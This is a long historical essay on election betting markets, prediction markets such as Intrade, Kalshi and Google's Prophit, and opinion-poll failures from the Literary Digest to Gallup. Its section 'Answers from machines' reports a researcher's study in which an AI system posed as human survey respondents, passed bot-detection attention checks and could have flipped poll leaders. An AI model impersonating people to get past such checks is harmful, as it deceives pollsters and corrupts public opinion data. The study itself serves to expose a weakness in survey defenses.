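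After the Civil War an organized market for election betting grew up in New York. At first gamblers bought shares in a pool, which the winners divided. In 1876 they staked $4 million on the contest between Rutherford Hayes and Samuel Tilden, which ended in a dispute that Congress settled. John Morrissey, the leading pool-seller and an active Democrat, cancelled the bets and returned the money minus his commission. Many bettors were unhappy, which added to the pressure on the state legislature to outlaw pool-selling.

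From the mid-1880s, bettors placed their bets through commissioners, who worked in the Broadway hotels and among the brokers of the Curb Exchange, an outdoor stock market. A bettor who backed a candidate at odds of 3 to 2 might stake $300 against another person's $200. The commissioner held the $500 and paid it to the winner, less 5 percent of the winnings. Odds of 3 to 2 imply a 60 percent chance that the candidate will win, so newspapers that printed the odds gave readers a forecast.

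In 1908 New York passed the Hart-Agnew Act against professional bookmaking. The act was aimed mainly at horse racing, but it also reduced election betting for several years. Betting commissioners responded by writing each bet as a memorandum between "friends" who agreed to transfer money, and by charging more for the legal risk. Betting had recovered by 1916, when Charles Evans Hughes, who had signed the act as governor, ran for president. Wall Street bet a record $10 million on that race, about $200 million in 2008 prices.

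Rhode and Strumpf (2004), in *Historical Presidential Betting Markets*, found that betting odds forecast elections remarkably well. In the fifteen presidential elections from 1884 to 1940, the mid-October favorite won eleven times and lost once, when Wilson beat Hughes. The other three races were too close to have a clear favorite. Fifteen elections is a small sample, and several were landslides that were easy to predict. Erikson and Wlezien (2012) found that the old markets were almost as accurate as later polls. Once polls existed, market prices added nothing to what the polls already showed.

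Organized election betting had largely disappeared by 1944. Rhode and Strumpf give several reasons:

- Scientific polls, which began in 1935, gave newspapers a forecast that nobody objected to on moral grounds.
- New York legalized betting at racetracks in 1939, so gamblers could bet several times a day instead of once or twice a year.
- Mayor Fiorello La Guardia cracked down on illegal gambling, including in brokers' offices.
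- High wartime taxes left Wall Street with less money to bet.
- Leading commissioners died or quit, one of them after gangsters killed an associate.

They give most weight to two causes, polls and rival gambling, and their counts of newspaper articles are consistent with this. A search of the New York Times finds between 10 and 13 articles on Wall Street betting odds in every presidential election year from 1916 to 1936, except 1924, when there were 47. For 1940 it finds 3, compared with 81 on the Gallup poll. But legal racetrack betting had begun the year before, so the counts can't separate the effects of the two causes.

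Britain's experience suggests that people still wanted to bet on politics after polls arrived. Election betting had dwindled there too by 1950, but it revived in 1963, when the bookmaker Ladbroke's took bets on who would succeed Harold Macmillan as Conservative leader. In 1964, after a generation of polling, British bookmakers took about £1 million in political bets. But the polls removed the newspapers' reason for following the odds. The New York ban of 1908 did much less damage than the polls, since the market's best year came eight years later.

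### The Policy Analysis Market

The modern revival began in 1988 with a small election market at the University of Iowa. In 2000 Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing program at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA to test such markets on defense questions, and funding began in 2001. *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, by Robin Hanson, is the fullest account. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped design the market, so he knows the details but is also defending his own project.

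Two firms won the first contracts, worth $100,000 each. One of them, Net Exchange, developed the Policy Analysis Market. Its team planned to cover the whole world but settled on eight Middle Eastern countries because the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, charged a lot to judge afterwards how unstable each country had been.

For each country and each quarter, traders would have forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement. Other contracts would have covered US economic output, world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. The team also left room for a few miscellaneous items it had not yet chosen.

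The designers cared most about bets that combined events. A trader who thought that Saudi Arabia would become less stable if American troops left could have bet on that, with the bet cancelled if the troops stayed. Planners could have compared the forecasts for each policy. They would have had to interpret the prices carefully, because troops might also leave in response to growing instability, and the prices would reflect that possibility too.

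Eight yes-or-no questions have 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of answers, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, there are 255 independent prices to set. Ordinary trading works poorly with so many prices. In an early simulation, a dozen students trading real money over a few days made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tried an automated market maker, which let six traders set 255 prices in five minutes in laboratory tests and was more accurate than the alternatives.

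If all outcomes start out equally likely, the operator's maximum loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Since *n* yes-or-no questions have 2ⁿ combined outcomes, the operator can let traders bet on every combination with the same maximum loss as running *n* separate markets. The team budgeted $50,000 to cover losses and limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

### July 28 and 29, 2003

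Registration for the Policy Analysis Market was to open on August 1 for a hundred testers, who would each receive $100 and start trading on September 1. The public would be able to join on January 1, 2004. On July 28, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, held a press conference and accused the Pentagon of planning to take bets on terrorist attacks and assassinations. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". The Pentagon cancelled the program the next morning. According to Hanson, nobody from Congress asked the team before the cancellation whether the accusation was correct or whether it could drop the offending parts, and DARPA said nothing.

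The accusation came partly from the project's own publicity. Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, had built a website with a sample trading screen faintly visible in the background. To make the screen colorful, he had listed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack among the miscellaneous items. In May, DARPA had described the research to Congress using the example of predicting a biological attack on Israel.

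Hanson calls the senators' charge false because the team did not plan contracts on individual terrorist attacks. The senators were wrong about the main design, but they had not invented the example. The plan included a contract on total Western casualties, and because the miscellaneous items were still undecided, visitors to the website could not know that an assassination would be excluded.

The market also belonged to an unpopular DARPA office. John Poindexter, a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, ran the office, which was also developing Total Information Awareness, a plan to search personal data for signs of terrorism. The Senate had voted to cut off the office's money over privacy before the press conference. Within days of it, newspapers reported that Poindexter would leave, and two months later all of the office's research ended. The market might not have opened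 to the public even without the press conference.

Hanson later studied the press coverage. The economics website Econlib (2005) reported that independent raters scored 396 pieces for favorability on a seven-point scale, and that later coverage tended to be more favorable. Hanson took this as evidence that better-informed journalists approved of the market, but he had designed the market himself. Using independent raters reduced the risk of biased scoring, but it didn't establish why later articles were friendlier. Anger may simply have faded, and magazine writers returning to a cancelled project weeks later probably found it interesting.

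*Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, Hanson's list of coverage that mentions him, shows that reporters had known about the idea for months before two senators denounced it. On March 17, 2003, the Chicago Tribune ran a front-page story on online betting pools, and a trade paper printed "Project Seeks Terror Clues in Marts". Neither caused a scandal. The public accepted or ignored the market until the senators spoke, and by then its only defenders were a few academics and a research agency that kept quiet.

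### Was it wrong, and could traders have rigged it?

Many people thought it indecent for a government to let traders profit from violent deaths, however good the forecasts. Defenders replied that investors already profit from war through oil and arms shares, and that life insurance pays out on death. But the insurance comparison partly supports the critics. Since 1774 British law has let people insure a life only if they have an interest in it, because strangers had been gambling on when famous people would die. English courts also refused to enforce bets on the events of a war or the death of a political leader. The philosopher Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), argues that such bets are objectionable for the dehumanizing attitude they express, though he allows that saving lives might sometimes justify them.

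That last defense only partly applied to the Policy Analysis Market, because the team was building a tool to forecast instability, not to warn of particular attacks. The moral case against the market was weaker for the same reason. Most of the planned contracts were bets on things like next quarter's economic growth in Jordan, which are hard to find repugnant.

The other worry was manipulation. The limits made it pointless for a terrorist to bet on his own attack. A $30 bet on an event priced at one cent could pay $3,000 at most, far less than he could make by betting against airline shares. A more serious possibility was that a hostile government would trade at a loss to mislead American analysts. Net Exchange's team had studied this from the start. In an experiment that Hanson published in 2006 with Ryan Oprea and David Porter, some traders had an incentive to push the price away from the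 truth, but the others allowed for this and the price stayed as accurate as before. Rhode and Strumpf likewise judged the New York odds fairly efficient despite attempts to manipulate them.

These findings ease the worry about manipulation only for markets where other traders have enough money to correct a false price. The Policy Analysis Market's low limits would have restrained those traders as much as the manipulator. No one can say how the market would have performed, since its largest test produced only 255 prices from six people in a laboratory.

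### Intrade

*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes how the offshore exchange Tradesports soon offered a bet on the scandal, a contract that paid $100 if Poindexter lost his job by the end of August 2003. When reports of his resignation appeared, the price rose to about $80 within minutes, hours before most people had heard the news.

The Irish company behind Tradesports also ran Intrade, which became the best-known prediction market of its day. Journalists quoted its prices throughout the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi later found that a single trader supplied about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the 2012 race, and lost nearly $4 million. During those weeks Intrade gave Romney a noticeably better chance than rival exchanges did. The trader may have believed Romney would win, but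 the case shows that one person could keep Intrade's prices out of line with those of other exchanges for days.

On November 26, 2012, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Intrade. The commission said that Intrade had offered Americans contracts on outcomes such as the gold price and the unemployment rate without being a registered exchange, and that it had broken a 2005 order to stop doing so. That day, Intrade told its American customers that they would have to close their accounts. On March 10, 2013, it stopped all trading, citing possible financial irregularities.

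Intrade's auditors found about $2.6 million in poorly documented payments to the founder, John Delaney, and others. Delaney had died near the summit of Mount Everest in May 2011. The company admitted that it held about $700,000 less than it owed its customers.

Intrade lost its main market because of the lawsuit, but the lawsuit did not cause the missing money, since the payments dated from 2010 and 2011. It may have exposed the shortfall, because the company had to find cash when Americans withdrew their balances, and fewer new deposits were arriving to hide the gap. The law also contributed indirectly to the losses. Earlier in 2012 the commission had refused to let Nadex, a registered exchange, list election contracts. Americans who wanted to trade more than small amounts on elections had to use an offshore site, where no American regulator checked that their money was still there.

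The Iowa market survived all this and still ran contracts on the 2024 presidential election. It limits each account to $500, a university runs it for research and teaching, and commission staff agreed in the early 1990s not to act against it. Few people have objected to it or would have noticed if it had closed.

### The return of election contracts

The rule that the commission used against Nadex came from a 2010 law. It lets the commission forbid an event contract that involves illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war or "gaming" if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest (CFTC, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). Congress had given the regulator the power to block the kinds of contract that caused the outcry in 2003. In 2010 Congress also banned futures on film box-office receipts, which the commission had just approved over the objections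 of the Hollywood studios.

Kalshi, a New York company, registered as an exchange and asked to list contracts on which party would control Congress. The commission refused in 2023, arguing that betting on elections was gaming and was illegal in many states. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the law concerns the event being bet on, and that an election is neither a game nor illegal. An appeals court declined to suspend her ruling on October 2, and Kalshi soon began taking bets on the presidential race.

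Polymarket, a rival that uses cryptocurrency, had paid a $1.4 million penalty in 2022 and agreed to block American users. Bettors traded more than $3 billion on its 2024 presidential contracts anyway. Polymarket returned to the United States in late 2025 after buying a licensed exchange. Trading on prediction markets registered with the commission passed $25 billion that year.

The commission changed sides as well. In 2024 it proposed a rule that would have banned election contracts. After the presidency changed party, it dropped its appeal against Kalshi in 2025 and withdrew the proposed rule in 2026. The replacement it proposed in June 2026 treats elections as contests rather than gaming, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*. In that proposal, the commission still considered contracts on terrorism, assassination and war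 highly likely to be against the public interest. It approved a final version on December 4, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

### The states and the sports bets

In January 2025 Kalshi began offering contracts on sports, which soon made up most of its trading. State governments, which either license and tax sports betting or forbid it, objected at once.

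Kalshi and the commission rely on the text of federal law, which gives the commission exclusive authority over "swaps" traded on its registered exchanges. The 2010 definition of a swap includes a contract that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". They argue that a football championship has commercial consequences, so a contract on the winner is a swap and state gambling law does not apply. The commission adds that Congress created it in 1974 because separate state rules were hampering national markets.

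The states reply that this definition would cover almost any bet. In 2010 Congress was dealing with the derivatives behind the financial crisis, and another federal law then stopped most states from legalizing sports betting. Congress is unlikely to have meant to permit such betting nationwide without mentioning it. The states explain Congress's intent better, but the companies can rely on the wording of the law.

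By November 2026, three federal appeals courts had ruled in disputes between Kalshi and state governments. The first sided with Kalshi against New Jersey in April. In August, another held that Kalshi's sports contracts were gambling under Nevada law (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*, 2026). The third let Ohio and Tennessee apply their gambling laws, although Kalshi had won in a lower court in Tennessee (ReadWrite, *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws*, 2026).

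New Jersey has asked the Supreme Court to decide. Its supporters include states, a Native American tribe and the National Football League (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies in late October, a day after the commission sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). California sued Kalshi on December 2, four years after its voters overwhelmingly rejected two proposals to legalize sports betting.

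### Insiders and deaths

The old objections have also returned. In January 2026 an account on Polymarket made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. Federal prosecutors later charged a US soldier with using classified information to place the bets. In February Israeli prosecutors charged a reservist and a civilian over bets on military operations. Kalshi fined a video editor for trading on what he knew about a YouTube star's unreleased videos.

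Insiders make prices more accurate, and an intelligence agency might well want their information. But ordinary traders lose money to them, secrets leak, and an official who has bet on a decision has a reason to change it. Insider trading therefore makes these markets more accurate but less legitimate, much as it did when the cardinals' attendants bet in 1549. The commission has chosen to supervise the exchanges more closely. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges must collect data on traders' identities under a rule that starts on January 29, 2027. In Congress, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to stop federal officials trading on inside knowledge, and Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced one to ban sports contracts on these exchanges.

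Kalshi also faced a version of the Arafat problem. When strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, 2026, Kalshi had an open contract on whether he would leave office. Its rules did not let traders profit from a death, so it paid out at the last price before he died. Traders who had expected the full dollar were angry, and so were critics who thought the contract should never have existed.

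### Does sports betting protect the forecasts?

Sports revenue means these companies don't depend on a legislature to approve their budget each year, as most judgment-aggregating institutions do. It can also pay for thinly traded contracts on inflation or interest rates, which might never cover their own costs. The commission's June proposal quoted Federal Reserve economists who think Kalshi's economic contracts may show the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys do. Millions of customers would also complain if the exchanges closed.

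New York's history gives two reasons for doubt. The 1908 act targeted racetrack bookmakers but also hurt election betting. In 1939, legal racetrack betting drew money and bookmakers away from elections. Something similar could happen now. Nevada's first order against Kalshi, in March 2025, covered election contracts as well as sports, and many states outlaw betting on elections. If the Supreme Court sides with the states, an exchange could lose its forecasting contracts in those states even though the dispute began over sports.

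The legal protection also depends on a regulator that opposed election contracts in 2024 and defended them in 2026, and a future president could appoint commissioners who change course again. Sports betting has given that regulator's opponents a popular cause. No state was suing Kalshi when it won its case over election contracts in 2024, but two years later 39 states wanted the Supreme Court to hear a case against it.

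Forecasting needs far less money than this. The Iowa market began with a few hundred traders and modest stakes. Sports betting has made the companies harder to close, but it has probably also increased the risk that their forecasts will be banned. A company that gave up sports betting would remove most of the states' complaint, but it would need someone else to pay for the forecasts.

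## Public errors and withdrawn consent: opinion polls

Opinion polls replaced New York's betting odds in the newspapers. Unlike most institutions that aggregate judgment, they are followed by an official count that shows everyone how wrong they were. The Literary Digest, an American weekly magazine, wrongly predicted the result of the 1936 presidential election and closed within two years. The three leading pollsters wrongly predicted the 1948 result, but polling survived.

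### Ten million ballots

The Literary Digest correctly predicted the winner of every presidential election from 1916 to 1932 by mailing out postcard ballots and counting the ones that came back. According to History Matters, a teaching website on American history, these polls made money and each ballot carried a subscription form. In 1936 the magazine mailed about 10 million cards and got back nearly 2.4 million. It forecast that Alf Landon, the Republican, would beat President Franklin Roosevelt by 54 percent to 41. Roosevelt won 61 percent and carried 46 of the 48 states.

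The usual explanation is that the magazine took most of its addresses from telephone books and car registration lists, and that people who could afford phones and cars in the Depression voted Republican. George Gallup, who had founded a rival polling firm in 1935, repeated this explanation throughout his career, but the best evidence against it comes from his own firm. In May 1937 its interviewers asked a national sample how they had voted, whether they had received a Digest ballot, and whether they had returned it.

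The political scientist Peverill Squire used those answers in 1988 to show that Roosevelt would have won the poll if everyone who received a ballot had returned it. In a rough calculation, he attributed 11 points of the error to the mailing list and 7 to non-response. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, found that about 64 percent of the ballot recipients in Gallup's sample said they had returned the card, when the true figure was 24 percent. Squire's estimate therefore gave too much weight to people who had replied, who favored Landon. After correcting for this, Lusinchi attributed 5.9 points of the error to the list and 13.7 to non-response.

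On these figures, 566 of every 1,000 people on the mailing list favored Roosevelt and 434 favored Landon. About 102 Roosevelt supporters and 136 Landon supporters returned their cards, which put Landon ahead by 57 percent to 43. The error from non-response is the share of people who don't reply, multiplied by the gap in support between those who reply and those who don't. Here 76 percent did not reply, and Roosevelt's support was 18 points higher among them than among those who did, which gives the 13.7-point error.

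Lusinchi's estimate rests on only 764 people who remembered receiving a ballot, and on an assumption about how to correct the answers of those who had not returned it. But the magazine's results in Chicago, Scranton and Allentown support it. The magazine had polled between a third and all of the registered voters in those cities, so owning a phone made no difference to who received a ballot, and Landon still came out ahead.

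### Why the magazine closed

The Digest's editors could not explain what had happened. They wrote that they had used the "same method" as before and had not tried to interpret the figures. There had been warnings in 1924 and 1928, when the magazine overestimated the Republican vote, as the political scientist Robert Brooks noted in a 1933 book quoted in *The Evolution of Presidential Polling* (Eisinger, 2003). In 1928 the magazine predicted that Herbert Hoover would win Massachusetts and Rhode Island by two to one, and he lost both. These errors did it little harm because it had still named the right president.

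In 1936 newspapers could also turn to a pollster who had been right. Before the count, Time printed the forecasts side by side. Gallup gave Roosevelt 40 states, and Archibald Crossley, another new pollster, gave him 37. More than sixty newspapers already subscribed to Gallup's service. Gallup had underestimated Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote by almost 7 points, slightly more than the Digest would have if every ballot had come back. But he had picked the winner, and his admirers praised his accuracy.

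The magazine was in trouble before the election. Its circulation had passed a million in the 1920s and then fallen well below that, as advertisers cut their spending and readers moved to newer weeklies such as Time. The publisher sold it in 1937, and it stopped appearing in February 1938. The failed poll probably hastened the end by discrediting the polls that had been the magazine's best advertisement, but nobody can say how long it would have lasted otherwise.

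### All three pollsters wrong together

In 1948 Gallup, Crossley and Elmo Roper all forecast that Thomas Dewey, the Republican, would beat President Harry Truman. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* lists their final figures as percentages of the vote.

| Forecast | Dewey | Truman | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roper | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| Gallup | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Crossley | 50 | 45 | 5 |
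| Actual result | 45 | 50 | 5 |

Gallup told reporters that undecided voters had gone to Truman and that polling was still "an infant science", according to Time. Some newspapers cancelled their subscriptions. Within about a week the Social Science Research Council, which represents the main American associations of social scientists, began to set up a committee of inquiry. The three pollsters opened their records, and the committee published its conclusions before the end of December. *The pre-election polls of 1948* (Mosteller, 1949) followed with nearly 400 pages of analysis.

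The committee found that the pollsters had stopped polling too early and been too confident. Roper had announced in September that he would publish no more polls because Dewey was certain to win, and Gallup's last interviews were more than a week old by election day. The committee estimated that about one voter in seven decided in the final two weeks, and that roughly three quarters of those chose Truman.

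The other problem was how the firms chose people to interview. All three used quota sampling, which gave each interviewer a target, such as a certain number of men over forty, and left the interviewer to find them. Interviewers tended to approach better-educated people, who leaned Republican, and Gallup had overestimated the Republican vote in each of the three previous presidential elections. Probability sampling costs more because it selects people at random, and the interviewer has to keep going back until the selected person is at home.

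The inquiry came from outside the polling firms, but Lusinchi, in a later article for *Annals of Science*, argues that the council wanted to protect the reputation of social science, which was losing a fight in Congress for a place in the planned National Science Foundation. Sample surveys were the field's proudest achievement. Statisticians such as Rensis Likert blamed the failure on quota sampling, and the committee kept that dispute from becoming the center of attention, though it still told the pollsters things they did not want to hear.

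The pollsters quickly began interviewing closer to election day and reporting how many voters were undecided. They were slower to change how they chose whom to interview, since newspapers wanted cheap, fast results. Roper tried probability sampling in 1949 and gave up. Gallup's firm moved to randomly chosen neighborhoods during the 1950s.

Elmo Wilson, president of the pollsters' association, opened its June 1949 conference by admitting that "the professional orchestra struck a discord" the previous November (Wilson, 1949). By 1952 the profession was perhaps too cautious. *Stouffer Says Odds Even on Adlai* (Lukas, 1952) reported that Samuel Stouffer, a member of the committee, thought the election could go either way. Gallup's last poll had Dwight Eisenhower on 47 percent, Adlai Stevenson on 40 and 13 percent undecided. Eisenhower won by 11 points, and Time pointed out that Gallup would have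 come within a point of the result if he had ignored the undecided voters, as he once did.

### When an error is fatal

In 1948 no rival had been right, so a newspaper that dropped Gallup had no better national poll to buy. The committee also gave editors a list of specific mistakes, some of which the pollsters could correct before the next election. Election polls were good publicity for the three firms, but most of their money came from market research for companies, so they could survive a bad election year.

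The Digest's method, like Gallup's, could have been repaired, at least in part. The Digest had asked its respondents how they voted in 1932, and far too many reported voting Republican. In 2017 the statisticians Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick used those answers to reweight the 1936 ballots, and Roosevelt came out ahead. The magazine had the information it needed to catch the error, but nobody there knew how to use it, and no committee of statisticians examined the poll.

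The size of a poll's error mattered less than whether the poll picked the winner. Gallup's error was larger in 1936, when he picked the winner and made his reputation, than in 1948, when he picked the loser and nearly ruined it. A forecaster can keep making errors for years if they happen not to change the predicted winner.

### Polls that Congress stopped

The US State Department lost its opinion surveys for a reason unrelated to their accuracy. From 1944 the National Opinion Research Center, an independent survey organization, asked Americans about foreign policy for the department under secret "emergency" contracts. Simpson (1994) argues in *Science of Coercion* that the contracts were probably illegal, because the law barred the department from spending money to influence Congress and it used the survey results to lobby Congress.

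Congress found out about the polling. The House Committee on Government Operations' *State Department public opinion polls* (1957) records six days of hearings that June and July. Eisinger describes an official telling the members that what they gathered from their constituents was only "congressional opinion". In its report, the committee called the polling illegal and warned the executive branch not to pay for polls with public money. The department ended the surveys that year.

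Some of the objection was about law, and some was about who speaks for the public, which members of Congress thought was their job. Few people outside the department defended the surveys, because hardly anyone outside it had seen the results. The survey organization continued to work for other clients.

Presidents kept polling after 1957, but their parties paid for the polls, which grew more elaborate and remained private. Richard Nixon's chief of staff refused to show a poll about veterans even to another senior aide. Members of Congress later commissioned their own polls and largely stopped complaining. The inquiry had ended one department's surveys and settled who could pay for later ones, but it did not give the public more access to them.

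### Owners who lost interest

Companies closed the two best-known recent operations, and neither closure followed an obvious failure. The site 538, which Nate Silver founded as FiveThirtyEight in 2008, averaged other firms' polls, graded the pollsters and turned the results into election forecasts. Its final forecast in 2024 was close to even. On March 5, 2025, its owner, ABC News, shut it and dismissed the remaining staff of about fifteen during wider job cuts at ABC and its parent company, Disney. Silver had left in 2023 and taken his forecasting model with him. He and others still publish polling averages, but readers lost a free public database and a widely used scorecard of pollsters' accuracy.

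Gallup stopped publishing its most famous measure, the presidential approval rating, in 2026. On February 11, Axios' *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026) reported that Gallup would no longer publish approval or favorability ratings of individual politicians. A spokesperson called this an evolution in how Gallup focuses its public research. Daily Research News' *Gallup to Discontinue Presidential Approval Ratings* (2026) gives a second reason, that the ratings were no longer where Gallup could make its "most distinctive contribution". The last reading was from December 2025, and Marquette Law School (2026) describes one of its researchers waiting in January for an update that never came.

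The timing made people suspicious, because President Trump's ratings were close to their lowest. The Independent asked Gallup whether the White House had been in contact with the company (*Gallup to end monthly presidential polls after 80 years*). A Gallup spokesperson replied that the change was "solely based on Gallup's research goals and priorities", which implies that there was no contact but does not explicitly deny it. Trump had by then sued another pollster, Ann Selzer, over a 2024 poll that showed him losing Iowa by 3 points. He won the state by 13. No public evidence shows that pressure led to Gallup's decision.

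Gallup's history suggests a more ordinary explanation. Its final poll in 2012 put Mitt Romney a point ahead of Barack Obama, who won by almost four. Gallup published a review of what had gone wrong, and for the 2016 election it stopped asking which candidate people would vote for. It now makes most of its money advising employers and other organizations. A poll that once advertised the firm can become a risk to it, especially when dozens of other pollsters measure the same thing. The main loss is the ability to compare presidents, since nobody else has asked about every president since the 1940s in the same words.

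### How accurate polls are now

American polls have underestimated Trump in three consecutive presidential elections. In 2016 the national polls were fairly close, but there were serious errors in states such as Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan, partly because the samples had too few white voters without college degrees, according to Brink News. In 2020 the national polls missed the margin between the candidates by 4.5 points on average, the worst result in forty years, according to the pollsters' association. In 2024 the final averages had Kamala Harris about a point ahead, but Trump won by one and a half. These errors are much smaller than Gallup's in 1948, when he missed the margin by more than 9 points.

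That is surprising given how few people still answer. The response rate of the Pew Research Center's telephone polls fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018. Polls by the New York Times and Siena College, which have a strong record, now get responses from about 2 percent of people or fewer. The Digest's response rate was more than ten times as high, yet Lusinchi concluded from the magazine's failure that any poll with a low response rate is probably biased.

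The formula for non-response error explains how this is possible. When 98 percent of people don't answer, nearly the whole gap between those who do and those who don't ends up in the result. Pollsters therefore have to shrink the gap, which they do by weighting for age, education, race and often past vote. This works if the people who answer resemble those in the same group who refuse, but not if refusing is itself linked to politics. One common explanation for the polling error in 2020 is that people who distrust institutions avoided pollsters and also preferred Trump, which weighting by age or education would not correct.

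### Answers from machines

Many polls have moved online, where companies pay people small sums to fill in questionnaires. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that answered surveys while posing as a person with a given age, income and background. It passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks, questions meant to catch bots and careless respondents. Such checks become less useful once AI systems can pass them, as do tests of AI ability. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election.

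The last figure sounds worse than it is, because those polls were nearly tied. In a poll of 1,500 people, a two-point lead is 30 people, so 31 fake answers for the other side reverse it. Those answers move each candidate's share by only about one point, less than the usual margin of error. But somebody who can add 31 answers can add 500, and Westwood's experiment shows that the usual defenses would miss them, though it doesn't show how often this already happens.

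A milder and common form of contamination is real respondents getting help from AI. In a 2025 study by the sociologists Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of paid online participants said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. The AI-written answers were more alike and more positive than those people wrote themselves, so a survey could understate disagreement even if every respondent were real.

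Pollsters can protect themselves by recruiting people by mail at randomly chosen addresses, as Pew does, and by checking identities. Both methods cost more and require more of participants, at a time when few people are willing to take part. Cheaper surveys will be the most exposed, and many of them cover subjects such as loneliness or trust in doctors, where no election result can reveal an error.

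## Judgments that no decision depended on, or that something cheaper replaced

When ABC News closed 538 and Gallup dropped its approval rating, no official had to delay a decision. Many institutions that aggregate judgment end this quietly, without a scandal or a determined enemy. Sometimes hardly anyone used their findings, or people had found a cheaper source.

An accurate body can still disappear if nobody uses its judgments. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) explain why in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report for the lending company Upstart. A forecast is worth the difference between the decisions people make with it and those they would have made without it.

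Suppose a manager has to decide today whether to book a $1 million advertising campaign for a new product. If the product ships on time, the campaign earns $3 million more than it cost, and if not, the $1 million is lost. Booking is worthwhile if the chance of shipping on time is above 25 percent. The manager guesses 70 percent, while a prediction market among the staff correctly puts the chance at 50 percent. She would book the campaign on either estimate, so the more accurate one was worth nothing for this decision. If the market had correctly put the chance at 10 percent and she had believed it, she would have avoided an expected loss of $600,000.

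### Google's first market

Google employees built the company's first internal prediction market, Prophit, in the working hours they could spend on their own projects. After it opened in April 2005, traders used an artificial currency, Goobles, to buy contracts on 25 to 30 questions each quarter, such as how many people would use Gmail by a certain date. At the end of the quarter, their Goobles became tickets in a raffle with $10,000 in prizes.

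Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that 1,463 of the 6,425 employees with accounts had traded at least once. About 30 percent of the markets were for fun, including one on the quality of a Star Wars film. Trading in these markets rose and fell with trading in the serious ones, so they probably didn't draw people away from them.

Prices were reasonably accurate but too optimistic. Contracts on outcomes good for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points on average. The gap was larger for questions with only two answers, where the outcome better for Google traded at 46 percent but came true only about 20 percent of the time. New employees were more optimistic than experienced ones, and both groups were more optimistic on days when Google's shares rose. The bias shrank as traders gained experience.

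Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, compared the markets at Google, Ford and the conglomerate Koch Industries with experts at each company. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Squaring keeps overestimates from cancelling out underestimates and gives large misses more weight. If an expert's forecasts of weekly car sales are wrong by 100, 200 and 300 vehicles, the mean squared error is (10,000 + 40,000 + 90,000) / 3, or about 46,700. Cutting that by 25 percent gives 35,000, but the typical miss, measured by the square root, falls only about 13 percent, from 216 vehicles to 187.

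The markets beat the experts at all three companies, by "as much as" 25 percent. That figure comes from Ford, where the market competed with professional sales forecasters. The comparison covered only six vehicle models over thirteen weeks, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. Google and Koch had no formal forecasts, so the researchers compared the markets with the ranges that a knowledgeable employee had chosen when setting up each question, and that employee may not have tried very hard.

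### Why Prophit ended

Google's executives did look at the market, whose prices appeared on the home page of the company's internal website. At one company-wide meeting, a senior executive discussed a post that the company had failed to fill for six quarters. Traders had bet heavily that it would fail again. "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company," he joked, and he announced changes to the search. Google filled the post that quarter. Supporters of these markets like to tell this story, but the executives already knew they had missed the target six times, so the market probably embarrassed them more than it informed them.

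It is unclear when Prophit closed. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021), Google's own later account, dates it from 2005 to 2007. But *Google Gets Answers as Staff Bets on GMail, 'Star Wars' Success* (Harrison, 2008) reported that it was still running in July 2008, when managers were using its results as a reference in strategy meetings. The 2011 closing date comes from a machine-written abstract of *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, an essay by the engineer Dan Schwarz. According to the abstract, American gambling law had also blocked a plan to open the market to the public.

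Google gave up a market for its own staff, which the legal problem doesn't explain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the market's founders left and nobody else knew what to do with it. Hewlett-Packard's market beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales, but it apparently ended when a collaboration with academics at Caltech did. If managers at either company had been relying on the prices, someone would have had a reason to find new people to run the market.

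Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, thought the company could not ask the most useful questions. Executives wanted to know, for example, whether an acquisition would go through, but anyone who saw the market's price on that question would then hold inside information under securities law.

Yagudin and colleagues list other reasons companies abandon these markets after a trial. Questions that are both useful to managers and attractive to traders are hard to write. A market might make decisions 20 percent better without anyone noticing. Robin Hanson, who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, blames office politics, because a public forecast that a project will be late removes its manager's excuses. Yagudin and colleagues are much surer that companies drop the markets than of any one explanation.

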